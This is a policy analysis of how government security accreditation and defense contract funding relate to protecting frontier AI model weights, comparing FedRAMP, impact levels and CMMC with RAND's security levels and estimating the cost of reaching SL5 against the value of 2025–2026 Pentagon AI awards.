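6. An integrator builds the model into the software that analysts and soldiers use. Palantir, a large defense software company, did this in its Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense. The integrator needs cleared staff and an authorization for its own software.
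7. The agency's authorizing official reviews what AWS and the integrator have submitted, accepts or rejects the remaining risk for a particular mission, and signs the authorization to operate. The agency then decides who gets an account.

Anthropic's part is mostly done after the second step. In principle, every assessor on this route could finish the job without visiting Anthropic's offices or logging in to its research servers.

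OpenAI has kept a larger role in its classified work. ExecutiveGov reports that the company will deploy only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and will keep control of its full set of technical safeguards. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that cleared engineers will help the government use the system and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. Employees ordinarily get clearances for contract work through a company that has a facility clearance, so this arrangement brings the government into closer contact with the developer than Claude's route did.

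Claude left the Secret network for reasons unrelated to accreditation. The Department stopped using Anthropic's products after the supply-chain designation, as a spokesperson confirms in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic, but on 25 September 2026 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which reissued the Department's rules on excluding suppliers from national security systems, defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert the *government's* system. A foreign service that secretly copied a supplier's weights without changing anything would not obviously fit this definition. Officials can exclude a supplier only after a risk assessment by the Department's intelligence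 chief, a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notice to Congress.

### Which models have which authorizations

AI models do not themselves have authorizations. Anthropic tells its customers that "AI models are software components, not cloud services," and that the authorization belongs to the service that hosts them. Companies still tend to announce that a model "is authorized," which makes it easy to miss whose security the assessors examined.

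According to OpenAI's list for government customers, the services it runs itself, government versions of ChatGPT and of its programming interface, are authorized only up to FedRAMP Moderate, while the versions hosted in AWS GovCloud have FedRAMP High and level 5. The list leaves out the Pentagon's ChatGPT Mil, which has level 5, and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. For classified work, Microsoft reports that DISA authorized Azure OpenAI at level 6 in early February 2025, and Microsoft (2025) also lists the service as authorized in its Top Secret cloud. Claude is similarly available at FedRAMP High through Amazon and, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* (2025), through Google. Anthropic also lists Claude for Government, a separate application, as a High-authorized product of its own.

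The Department of War certifies all the tools on the Pentagon's portal at level 5. Google's Gemini for Government was the first of them. The department lists Grok as Starshield AI.

| Product | Authorization | Who hosts it | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | Anthropic's own product | Anthropic |
| Claude through a cloud provider | FedRAMP High | AWS; Google | Anthropic |
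| Claude through a cloud provider | Levels 5 and 6 | AWS | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT and API, FedRAMP versions | FedRAMP Moderate | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API and Codex (a coding tool) in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, level 5 | AWS | OpenAI |
| Azure OpenAI | Level 6, Top Secret | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| ChatGPT Mil | Level 5 | An unnamed government cloud | Vincent |
| Gemini for Government | Level 5 | Google | Department of War |
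| Grok for Government | Level 5 | Not stated | Department of War |

Anthropic's entries describe where an agency could use Claude, and the Defense Department no longer does.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, to put their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks. Breaking Defense described the companies' AI as approved for those networks, but some companies were still finalizing contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. The table omits these agreements because the announcement is weak evidence that any particular system had finished accreditation.

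Google can both supply the model and get the cloud that hosts it accredited, because it is a developer and a cloud provider. For Claude and OpenAI's models, the more sensitive the data, the more likely Amazon or Microsoft holds the accreditation. Those companies separated the networks and staffed them with cleared people, and they had government clouds before frontier models existed.

### The regimes beside RAND's security levels

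RAND's measures for SL3 and above go further than these standards, mainly by making weights hard to copy even for people with legitimate access.

| RAND measure | Closest accreditation requirement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: reach weights only through software that hinders copying | Access rules and logs under FedRAMP and NIST SP 800-171 | Someone with permission to read a file can usually copy it |
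| SL3: approval by more than one person | Dual authorization in NIST SP 800-172 | CMMC Level 3 leaves this requirement out of its 24 |
| SL3: defenses against insiders | Clearances and an insider threat program under Part 117 | They center on cleared staff and classified systems |
| SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave | FedRAMP High controls against unauthorized transfer | A provider can meet them with software and without a fixed limit |
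| SL4: confidential computing | Encryption of stored and transmitted data | Data can be unencrypted while a chip processes it |
| SL5: weights on a completely isolated network | Level 6 and Top Secret networks, separate from the internet | Many people and systems share each network |
| SL5: supervision of everyone with access | Controlled entry to secure rooms under Directive 705 | Cleared staff can usually work there alone |

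The match gets worse at the higher levels of the table's technical measures. A system at level 6 has the most costly feature of SL5, separation from the internet, but may lack the hardware limits and confidential computing that RAND calls for at SL4. The Secret network was also built for a great many people to share information, while SL5 limits access to one very valuable file to a small number of people. "Secret" therefore doesn't correspond to any single RAND level.

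The regimes protect quite well against particular kinds of theft. Any of the control-based regimes would make it harder to get in with a guessed password or through an unpatched server, which are among the most ordinary of the 38 routes that RAND listed. CMMC Level 3 adds yearly penetration tests, active hunting for intruders and a plan for supplier risks. Directive 705 addresses burglary and listening devices, and the facility clearance addresses spies who come in as investors or employees. A developer that did all of this everywhere it stores its weights would be considerably better protected than most companies, but it would still have little defense against a trusted engineer with permission to read the weights and a way to send them out.

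### Why the developer's own secrets are covered by accident

The regimes protect a model when it happens to be in the same place as the government's data. The locks, logs and administrators that protect an agency's documents on a level 5 Bedrock server also protect Claude's weights there, but assessors test those controls because of the documents.

The federal regulation on controlled unclassified information (CUI) excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from the government or originate on its behalf. Weights that a developer trains with its own money on its own data would normally fall outside it, however dangerous the model is. Information can be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. If a developer retrained a model on Secret documents for an agency, the new weights could well count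 as classified, but the original weights on the company's research servers would not.

FedRAMP levels likewise depend on how much damage a breach would do to an agency. An agency that used a powerful model only to summarize public comments could choose a Low or Moderate service, even if the model could find unknown security flaws in other people's systems.

Commercial audits are no broader than government accreditation. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products covered by each of its commercial and governmental security audits, and every entry is something OpenAI sells. The government versions of its products are also separate from the commercial ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, government customers have to send their requests to a designated address, and their web version of ChatGPT supports only ordinary chat.

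Under the federal-use option that Mitch and colleagues describe, the General Services Administration would extend FedRAMP to authorize AI developers themselves. The review would deliberately cover the developer's own practices, with an outside assessor checking whether it built its models securely, and the government could suspend or revoke the authorization. But the requirements would still rise with the sensitivity of the government's data and the impact of its use. The option also has no explicit goal of stopping state attackers, unlike the law they propose for all high-risk developers.

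## How contract money can reach a security budget

An accreditor can demand a security control without the government paying for it. Who pays depends on the contract's payment terms, which come from a separate set of rules. Money or help can reach a developer's security budget in five ways:

- a security task with its own price in the contract
- a share of the company's overhead, which the government repays under a cost-reimbursement contract
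- the margin the company earns inside a fixed price
- free security services from government agencies
- the prospect of future sales, which leads the company to spend its own money

### Security as a priced task

The most direct way is for an agency to order the security work. It could ask a developer to build a hardened store for its core weights, agree on a price, and pay only after the store passes inspection.

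Security work has to fall within the contract's scope, and the agency has to pay for it with money that Congress provided for that kind of purpose. OpenAI's prototype agreement of June 2025 drew on research, development, test and evaluation funds, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Those funds would suit a new kind of protected server better than guards' wages at an existing data center.

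The Defense Department has more freedom when it uses an other transaction agreement. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and the accounting firm BDO notes in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* that the parties can negotiate terms such as data rights. They could also negotiate security terms. The law requires a prototype project to be relevant to the military's effectiveness, but protecting a model that the military relies on could plausibly qualify.

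There is no public sign that the Department has bought protection for core weights this way. Its announcement of the OpenAI award, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, describes prototype AI capabilities for "warfighting and enterprise" problems. A $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and U.S. Cyber Command, also listed by HigherGov (2025), pays for training on an AI platform. The passages that the government redacted before The Intercept obtained the 2025 agreements could still include security tasks.

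### Overhead under a cost-reimbursement contract

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays what the contractor spends on the work, usually with a fee. Some costs belong to a single contract, such as the wages of an engineer who works on nothing else. Others support the whole business, such as rent, accounting and most cybersecurity. The company pools these indirect costs and divides them among all its work in proportion to a measure such as labor or total cost. The government then repays the share assigned to each cost-reimbursement contract.

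Part 31 of the FAR governs which costs the government will repay. Under the general test in *Determining allowability* (2026), a cost must be reasonable, allocable to the contract, in line with the applicable accounting standards, consistent with the contract's terms, and within Part 31's specific limits. A reasonable cost is one that a prudent person would incur in a competitive business. An allocable cost benefits the contract or is necessary to the business as a whole, and the contract carries only a fair share of it. Contracting officers decide which costs meet the test and set the final overhead rates, following procedures in a Defense Contract Management Agency manual, DCMA (2024).

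Ordinary cybersecurity should easily pass as a prudent business expense, because every sensible company spends money on it. Security at SL5 might be harder to justify, because no competitor has it and an official could ask whether a prudent business would buy it. The developer could answer that it is a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services than any ordinary business. If the contract itself called for SL5, the official would have little reason to ask.

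Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a company-wide security upgrade that covers its research servers, and puts the cost in overhead. If its only government work is one cost-type contract that makes up 2 percent of its business, the government repays 2 percent of the upgrade, or $1 million, and the developer pays the other $49 million. If the developer instead sold the government a commercial product at a fixed price, it would receive that price and no separate payment for the upgrade.

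If the developer leaves the research servers unchanged and builds a $5 million enclave that only the government contract uses, it can charge the enclave's whole cost to that contract.

| Illustrative spending | Repaid under a cost-type contract | Repaid as a separate item under a fixed-price commercial sale |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million company-wide upgrade, government share 2 percent | $1 million | Nothing |
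| $5 million enclave for the government contract only | $5 million | Nothing |

A developer pays nothing for security spending on the enclave but 98 cents of each dollar it spends on securing the whole company. The cost rules therefore give developers an incentive to spend on security that benefits only the government. The reason for these rules is fair, since taxpayers should not pay to protect a company's commercial business, but accountants count the core weights as part of that business.

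The $1 million is also a high estimate. Companies usually spread the cost of equipment over several years, so the government would repay it in installments. If half of the government work were fixed-price, the repayment would fall to $500,000.

### What the Defense Department has said about CMMC costs

The Department has had this argument with its contractors over CMMC. Officials announced in 2019, while designing the scheme, that cybersecurity would be an allowable cost (Federal News Network, *Why DoD's decision to make cybersecurity an 'allowable cost' matters*). The law firm Akin Gump warned in *CMMC and the Three Cs* that the statement was too broad for contractors to rely on, partly because so many different costs could count as CMMC costs. Katie Arrington, the official in charge, expected most companies to pay $1,000 a year or less to keep their certification (Doubleday 2020, *Defense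 Dept. pushing to keep cyber certification costs to $1,000 per year*).

The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), does not promise to cover companies' compliance costs. Companies had asked for grants, loans, tax credits and direct reimbursement. The Department replied that subsidies and the question of how companies recover the cost of assessments were outside the scope of the rule. It did not change the ordinary test of whether a cost is allowable, meaning eligible to be charged to a government contract. It accepted that its own contract costs might rise, but wrote that the cost of handling sensitive information "needs to be built into each organization's business model."

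The Department's cost estimates also leave out some security costs. It put an outside Level 2 assessment at roughly $118,000 per three-year cycle for a larger company, including the yearly statements that the company still complies. That figure excludes the security measures themselves, because contractors have been required to have them in place since the end of 2017. The Department excluded them even for companies new to defense work, which have to buy everything at once. For Level 3, it counted the additional measures because they were new, and estimated about $21 million up front and $4 million a year for a larger company. ACRA's *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance*, a notice from a trade association of heritage consultants, cites a Small Business Administration estimate of up to about $593,800 for certification, much higher than the Department's Level 2 figure. The gap probably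 reflects different views of which costs belong to CMMC.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether contractors can recover the cost of complying with the Department of Defense's cybersecurity rules. The law firm McGuireWoods wrote in *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity Standards for Contractors* (2025) that companies that were behind on the older rules "may not pass along the costs of becoming compliant" to the Department. The consultancy iQuasar argues in *Are CMMC compliance costs recoverable* that companies can put CMMC costs in overhead and spread them across their government work, because CMMC is a condition of winning contracts.

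iQuasar is closer to the text of the 2024 rule, which does not forbid recovery. But its argument helps only a company with cost-type contracts. A company that sells at a fixed price can raise its price and hope that the customer accepts it, and a company that has yet to win a contract has nobody to charge.

When the Department suspended CMMC's second phase in July 2026, it set up a task force to review the whole program. The task force's report was due in mid-September, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Any change would matter little to frontier developers, because even the Level 3 estimate is small next to their revenue and CMMC's exemptions keep most of their government work out of the program.

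### The margin in a fixed price

Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives the agreed sum whatever it spends. If a developer sells an agency $10 million of access to a model and spends $8 million providing it (illustrative figures), it could use the remaining $2 million for better security, more computing power, a larger sales team or anything else. The agency has paid for a product and has no say in how the company uses that money.

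Frontier models are mostly commercial products, in that the developer sells much the same thing to the public. Federal rules bar cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products, and sellers of these products generally don't have to give the government certified cost data, which are figures the seller formally vouches for. The contracting officer judges the price by comparing it with what other customers pay, and so cannot tell whether 1 percent or 20 percent of it is for security.

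Congress recently made the seller's costs even harder to see. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act raised the threshold for certified cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million and strengthened the preference for commercial products, according to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*. Section 1826 of the act also exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from the cost principles in FAR Part 31, from certified cost data, and from the Department's requirements for accounting systems. A company of any size counts as nontraditional if for at least a year it has had no defense contract or subcontract subject to the full set of federal cost accounting standards, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic very probably qualify, and Google may. xAI is harder to place because its parent, SpaceX, does a great deal of defense work.

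The exemption has no dollar limit and the Department has to grant it, according to the consultancy Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor*, which was written when the detailed regulations were still to come. But the head of a contracting office can waive or narrow it, according to the consultancy HKA. Under the exemption, nobody can use Part 31 to refuse an item of a developer's security spending, but the developer also does not need to keep the kind of accounts that would show the government how much of its money went on security.

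A fixed price can rise if the government adds requirements after the contract is signed. The contractor can ask for what the FAR calls an equitable adjustment, normally within 30 days of the change. In *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, Redstone GCI advised contractors to reserve this right in case the suspension forced them to redo work. If an agency changed an existing FAR contract to require stronger protection of core weights, the developer could bill for the extra cost. Other transaction agreements handle changes as the parties have agreed.

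### Free government services

Agencies can also give a developer help that it would otherwise have to buy. NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers defense contractors a filter that blocks connections to known malicious web addresses, scans of their internet-facing systems, and intelligence about current threats. The Defense Department also keeps a list of free services and training, and refers contractors to it in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Department staff carry out CMMC Level 3 assessments without charge.

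A company generally qualifies for the NSA services by having a defense contract or access to the Department's nonpublic information, and the cost rules do not affect eligibility. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers free vulnerability scans to critical infrastructure operators whether or not they have defense contracts, so those scans are not a benefit of having one.

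These services are worth little in cash to a company with billions in revenue, but they can cover more of the company than accreditation does. A filter for malicious addresses can protect every machine on the corporate network, including the computers of researchers who can read the weights. It mostly stops ordinary attacks, though, and does not stop an employee from copying a file. Threat intelligence could be much more valuable, because a developer cannot buy what NSA learns by spying.

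Government red teams would probably be the most valuable of these services if they could also test the research systems. Mitch and colleagues recommend expanding AI developers' access to government penetration testing, which suggests they found current access too limited. No frontier developer has published a list of the NSA services it uses.

### Spending in the hope of future sales

A company usually has to meet security requirements before an agency will buy from it, so it spends its own money first. Businesses that commented on the Defense Department's CMMC rule complained that recovering the money could take years. The department refused to give small firms extra time.

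The rules on who may sell affect how much the prospect of a sale is worth to a developer, and the developer decides how much to spend in response. Suppose accrediting a separate enclave costs $20 million, and the developer estimates a 60 percent chance of earning $40 million in profit from government customers. The expected profit is $24 million, so the enclave is worth building. A $50 million company-wide upgrade is not, unless it is required or brings other benefits.

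Accreditation for government work can also help a developer attract other customers, which makes it more valuable. A news report on LexisNexis about OpenAI's partnership with Amazon Web Services suggests that large corporate clients often see high-stakes government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. But a client impressed by a Pentagon contract is unlikely to ask which systems the security authorization covered.

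A developer can also lose the income that was supposed to justify the expense. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's government contracts, which took away much of that income, though the company could still use whatever it had learned in preparing its products.

### Which routes the developers' agreements use

The Defense Department's announcement of OpenAI's 2025 agreement calls it a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement." In a fixed-amount agreement, the government pays set sums, usually when the company reaches agreed milestones, rather than repaying recorded costs, so OpenAI cannot claim overhead under this agreement. Other transaction agreements can also pay according to recorded spending, and those could cover a share of overhead on whatever terms the parties negotiate.

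Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* describes all four 2025 awards as purchases of widely available commercial technology rather than custom military research. The other three awards are therefore likely to have fixed payments too, though the Department's press release does not confirm this.

Under other transaction law, a traditional contractor may have to pay a third of a prototype project's cost itself, unless a nontraditional or small company plays a significant part in the project. Developers that count as nontraditional can normally avoid this, but the law doesn't provide them any money for security.

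When an agency uses a model through Amazon, Microsoft or an integrator such as Palantir, the government pays that company. Some of the money pays for the security of the cloud or the integrated product. The developer receives whatever its private agreement with that company provides, which is in effect another fixed-price sale.

| Route | What decides it | Frontier developers' agreements |
|---|---|---|
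| Priced security task | Scope of the work and type of funds | None in the public descriptions |
| Reimbursed overhead | FAR Part 31, or negotiated terms in an other transaction agreement | Ruled out for OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement; unlikely but unconfirmed for the other three |
| Margin in a fixed price | Price negotiation, usually without cost data | Possible, but depends on the price and on the company's choice |
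| Free services | Eligibility as a defense contractor | Available in principle; use not public |
| Future sales | Accreditation as a condition of sale | Applies to every developer that wants government business |

The prospect of future sales probably explains most of what developers have spent on security for government work. Profits from government contracts can have covered little of it so far, since the government had committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI when it announced the prototype agreement, and in August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for $1 (GSA 2025).

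### Records that would settle the question

The public cannot see the payment schedules, the full statements of work or any security attachments for the 2025 agreements or the 2026 agreements for classified networks. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending, the government's public spending site. He adds that the administration has been phasing out anonymous access to the Federal Procurement Data System, which used to be the main public record of military AI contracts.

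An unredacted copy of each agreement would show whether the Department has ordered any security work and whether it pays fixed sums or reimburses recorded costs. The most important parts are the statement of work and the milestone list. A milestone such as "complete security assessment" would still need to specify which system is assessed, because the developer could meet it by assessing only an enclave.

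Companies with cost-type contracts submit a yearly claim to the government to settle their indirect cost rates. The claim would show how much security spending was in the overhead pools and what share the government repaid. A developer with no cost-type work would have no such claim, and confirming that would rule out repayment through overhead under ordinary contracts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can generally examine the records of prototype agreements that pay more than $5 million, although the law exempts some companies that have done no other auditable government work in the past year.

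To find out what a developer did with its profit on a fixed-price agreement, a researcher would need the company's security budgets from before and after it began selling to the Defense Department, broken down by system, and the internal papers in which managers asked for the money and gave their reasons. Neither the agreements nor an audit of claimed costs would show this.

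## Contract values against the cost of the highest security level

The Defense Department's main awards to frontier developers could pay up to $200 million each, but the latest public records show that it had committed only about 1 percent of that. No full price for SL5, the highest security level, seems to be public. A rough estimate based on the costs of its parts is above $1 billion for one developer over two years. An award would cover only a small share of that, even if the Department paid the full $200 million and the developer spent all of it on security.

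### The four awards of 2025

The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) announced OpenAI's agreement, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) announced those of Anthropic, Google and xAI (listed as AIQ Phase LLC). The notices describe all four agreements in almost the same words and give each a value of $200 million. Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's agreements are therefore fixed-amount agreements like OpenAI's, and none of the four repays overhead.

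The buyer was the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the military. CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows," software that carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The office's head, Doug Matty, expected to use them in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Neither the announcement nor the contract notices mentioned the security of the developers' own systems.

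Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million, though headlines often treated that figure as a payment. Google's announcement, Kelly (2025), *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, mentions the ceiling only in the body text. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are orders for particular pieces of work. The four awards add up to $800 million only if the Department exercises every option, and Breaking Defense noted at the time that this was not guaranteed.

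The length of the agreements is less clear. The notices listed July 2026 as the estimated completion date, and Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's short schedule with other large Pentagon technology contracts, some of which spread their headline value over a decade. But Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and federal records now show all four running until mid-2027, so two years is the better assumption for calculating yearly value.

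### What the government has committed

The Department obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing, or just under $8 million in all. That is 1 percent of the combined ceiling.

OpenAI's federal award record, as HigherGov reproduces it, was last modified on 31 March 2026 and still showed total obligations of about $2 million. The end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The February 2026 amendment under which OpenAI was to place engineers inside the military therefore either added almost no money or did not yet appear in the record.

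The August 2025 records for Anthropic, Google and xAI each show $1,999,998 committed. The Department may have committed more to Google and xAI since then. None of the four records gives $200 million as the potential value. Most likely, the Department has ordered a first phase worth about $2 million, and the rest of the ceiling covers orders it may never place.

Defense contracts often have high ceilings but little committed money. When the weapons maker Anduril signed an Army agreement with a $20 billion ceiling in March 2026, its president, Matthew Steckman, said "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle," as Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) reports. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* reports that the gap between obligated and potential value grew across all federal AI contracts. Agencies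 had obligated $261 million of a potential $355 million (about 74 percent) in its 2022 count, and $675 million of a potential $4.6 billion (about 15 percent) in its 2024 count.

Some contracts with high ceilings do lead to large awards. Palantir has a ten-year Army agreement with a $10 billion ceiling, and Observer reports that Palantir received about $175 million in two awards between 31 August and 17 September 2026. That is almost as much as a frontier developer could earn from its whole 2025 award. Palantir sells finished military software, and if it builds a developer's model into a product, the developer gets only what Palantir agrees to pay for the model.

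### The agreements of 2026

The more important deals of 2026 put models on classified networks, and none of their values appear to be public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced one such agreement on 27 February, according to Fortune. The safeguards OpenAI controls under the agreement concern how the military uses the model, and nothing public suggests that they extend to OpenAI's research servers. xAI also agreed to put Grok on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

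The May agreements covered Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, and The American Bazaar reports that Oracle joined later. Anthropic was not among the eight. The Department announced that 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI portal in five months, according to DW, but that figure doesn't measure what the companies earn. As of September, the Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so the unspent part of Anthropic's contract ceiling is probably worth nothing.

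Google Cloud announced a $48 million agreement with the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the military's supplies. That is 24 times what the Department had obligated on Google's frontier AI award, but it is for a cloud system for the agency's data. OpenAI's separate $3.5 million agreement with Cyber Command is also larger than the sum obligated on its $200 million award. Intelligence agencies rarely publish contract values, so these figures leave out any money they pay.

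### What the sprint would include

Nevo's proposal for a national program is still the fullest public list of what SL5 would require, but it has no total budget. The table sorts its five areas of work by whether their costs would be mostly one-time or annual.

| Area | Main work | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audits of the code that AI companies rely on; tools that rewrite insecure programs; mathematical proof that critical code behaves as intended | Mostly one-off research |
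| Hardware | Release of government anti-tamper technology; research on secure chips; a map of the supply chain | Mostly one-off |
| Personnel | Screening of staff with sensitive access; monitoring; protection for key people | Mostly yearly |
| Facilities | A feasibility study, small pilot sites, then full-scale secure data centers | One-off, then running costs |
| Integrated operations | Simulated attacks every quarter by NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA; intelligence about threats | Yearly |

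The only price in Nevo's plan is the tens of billions of dollars he expects full-scale data centers to cost. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Pilot sites would come first, and would run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, they could also take in a model whose developer discovered after training that it was dangerous. Nevo expects the government to pay for much of this directly, not through the price of AI services.

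"Tens of billions" is probably a poor measure of what security costs, because it seems to cover the whole data center, including buildings, power and chips that a developer would need with or without SL5. The useful number is how much more a secure site costs than an ordinary one, and nobody has published it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), drew on 21 experts and concluded that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to add later. AI companies are building data centers very quickly, and each one they finish without those features will cost more to secure.

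The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes what the extra money would buy. It would keep the weights in a "weight enclave," a zone inside a larger isolated network, where only tested and approved code can run. Each enclave would sit in one building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The building would need controlled entry points and shielding against leaked signals, and any link to another secure site would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The walls and devices are mostly one-off costs. But nobody could enter the protected area alone, and this rule could double annual wage costs for some jobs.

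The draft also describes the attacker these measures should stop as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget is five times the ceiling of a 2025 award and 500 times the amount obligated at signing. The comparison gives a sense of scale, though a defender does not have to match an attacker's spending.

### Time and lost research speed

Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from two or three years for Nevo's sprint to five years in the Effective Altruism Forum post. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, aims for 2028 or 2029. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and chips already exist, and chip features take years to develop. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection,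 and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

SL5 may be possible sooner for data centers that only run trained models, a task known as inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such sites can be built today with proven technology. Its proposed design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Because the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few people inside, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The conclusion is more hopeful than RAND's 2024 view that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but it doesn't cover training and research, where developers keep their core weights.

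Strict security could be most expensive in research. Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, warned in the conference talk *Security* that dividing information as strictly as US government programs do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs." She also doubted that leading engineers would move to remote sites to be near the data centers. The draft standard's limits on outgoing data would also make it harder to train one model across several sites, which developers increasingly want to do, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. Anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft mentions a daily delivery as a possible way to keep the sites in step, but says that training across distant sites may be infeasible.

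Anthropic's prototype isolated environments could give the first measurement of how much research speed is lost. Until a developer publishes one, any figure is a guess.

Opening a site late also costs money. Using a financial model of data centers, Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay in opening a 100-megawatt US site costs more than $500 million over the site's life. The model covers delays in general, such as waiting for a power connection. If secure construction caused the delay, the loss would be similar.

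### A price built from parts

These pieces allow a rough estimate for one developer that wants SL5 for its main weights. It assumes that someone else has invented the missing tools and treats "tens of billions" as a single $20 billion site. The price of the site and the cost of delay come from published estimates, but the other figures are illustrative: $400,000 a year for each security employee and $10 billion a year for the developer's research.

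| Part | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of a secure site, one-off | $1 billion (5 percent of the site) | $5 billion (25 percent) |
| Late opening, one-off | $125 million (100 megawatts, three months) | $2.5 billion (1,000 megawatts, six months) |
| Guards, vetting and monitoring, per year | $40 million (100 people) | $200 million (500 people) |
| Slower research, per year | $100 million (1 percent) | $1 billion (10 percent) |
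| Total over two years | $1.4 billion | $9.9 billion |

The range is wide, and the true figure could fall outside it. The extra cost of the site is the largest part of the low case. In the high case, lost time of both kinds makes up nearly half the total, so a developer might worry more about delay than about the cost of locks and guards.

The cost of SL4 is even harder to estimate. Thiergart thinks developers can reach it without the cooperation between companies and government that SL5 requires. The Department's estimate for the top level of CMMC works out to about $29 million over two years for a larger company. SL4 must cost more than that, because CMMC's top level is only one item on RAND's list for SL3. The low SL5 estimate of $1.4 billion is a reasonable upper limit.

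### The awards against the price

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. It no longer sells to the Department, but it can serve as an example of a leading developer. A contract that paid its full $200 million ceiling over two years would bring in $100 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of that revenue. The sum obligated at signing is about $1 million a year, or 0.002 percent.

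A developer would not spend all of this income on security, because it also has to provide the service. The table shows security spending at 5, 20 and 100 percent of the income. The last two columns compare two years of that spending with the low and high estimates of the cost of SL5.

| Money received | Share spent on security | Security money per year | Share of $47 billion revenue | Share of low SL5 estimate | Share of high SL5 estimate |
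|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ceiling | 5 percent | $5 million | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Full ceiling | 20 percent | $20 million | 0.04% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Full ceiling | 100 percent | $100 million | 0.2% | 14% | 2% |
| Obligated sum | 5 percent | $50,000 | 0.0001% | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Obligated sum | 20 percent | $200,000 | 0.0004% | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| Obligated sum | 100 percent | $1 million | 0.002% | 0.14% | 0.02% |

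In the best case, the Department orders everything it can, the developer spends nothing on delivering the service, and the contract money covers about a seventh of the low estimate. If the developer spent a more plausible 20 percent of the obligated sum on security, it would have $200,000 a year, half the cost of one security worker in the estimate above.

The awards would cover more of the cost of meeting ordinary government security rules. A developer that received the whole ceiling and spent a fifth of it on security would spend $40 million over two years, enough to cover the Department's $29 million estimate for CMMC's top level. The obligated sum would cover only about 7 percent of that estimate.

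### How a small sum can still change a decision

Comparing a contract with the whole cost of SL5 can be misleading, because companies decide on one upgrade at a time and already have their own reasons to buy most of them. For example, a developer will not buy a $10 million device to limit outgoing data if it expects only $9 million in benefits. If a defense contract requires the device and brings $2 million in profit before the cost of the device, buying it makes sense, even though the contract covers only a fifth of the price.

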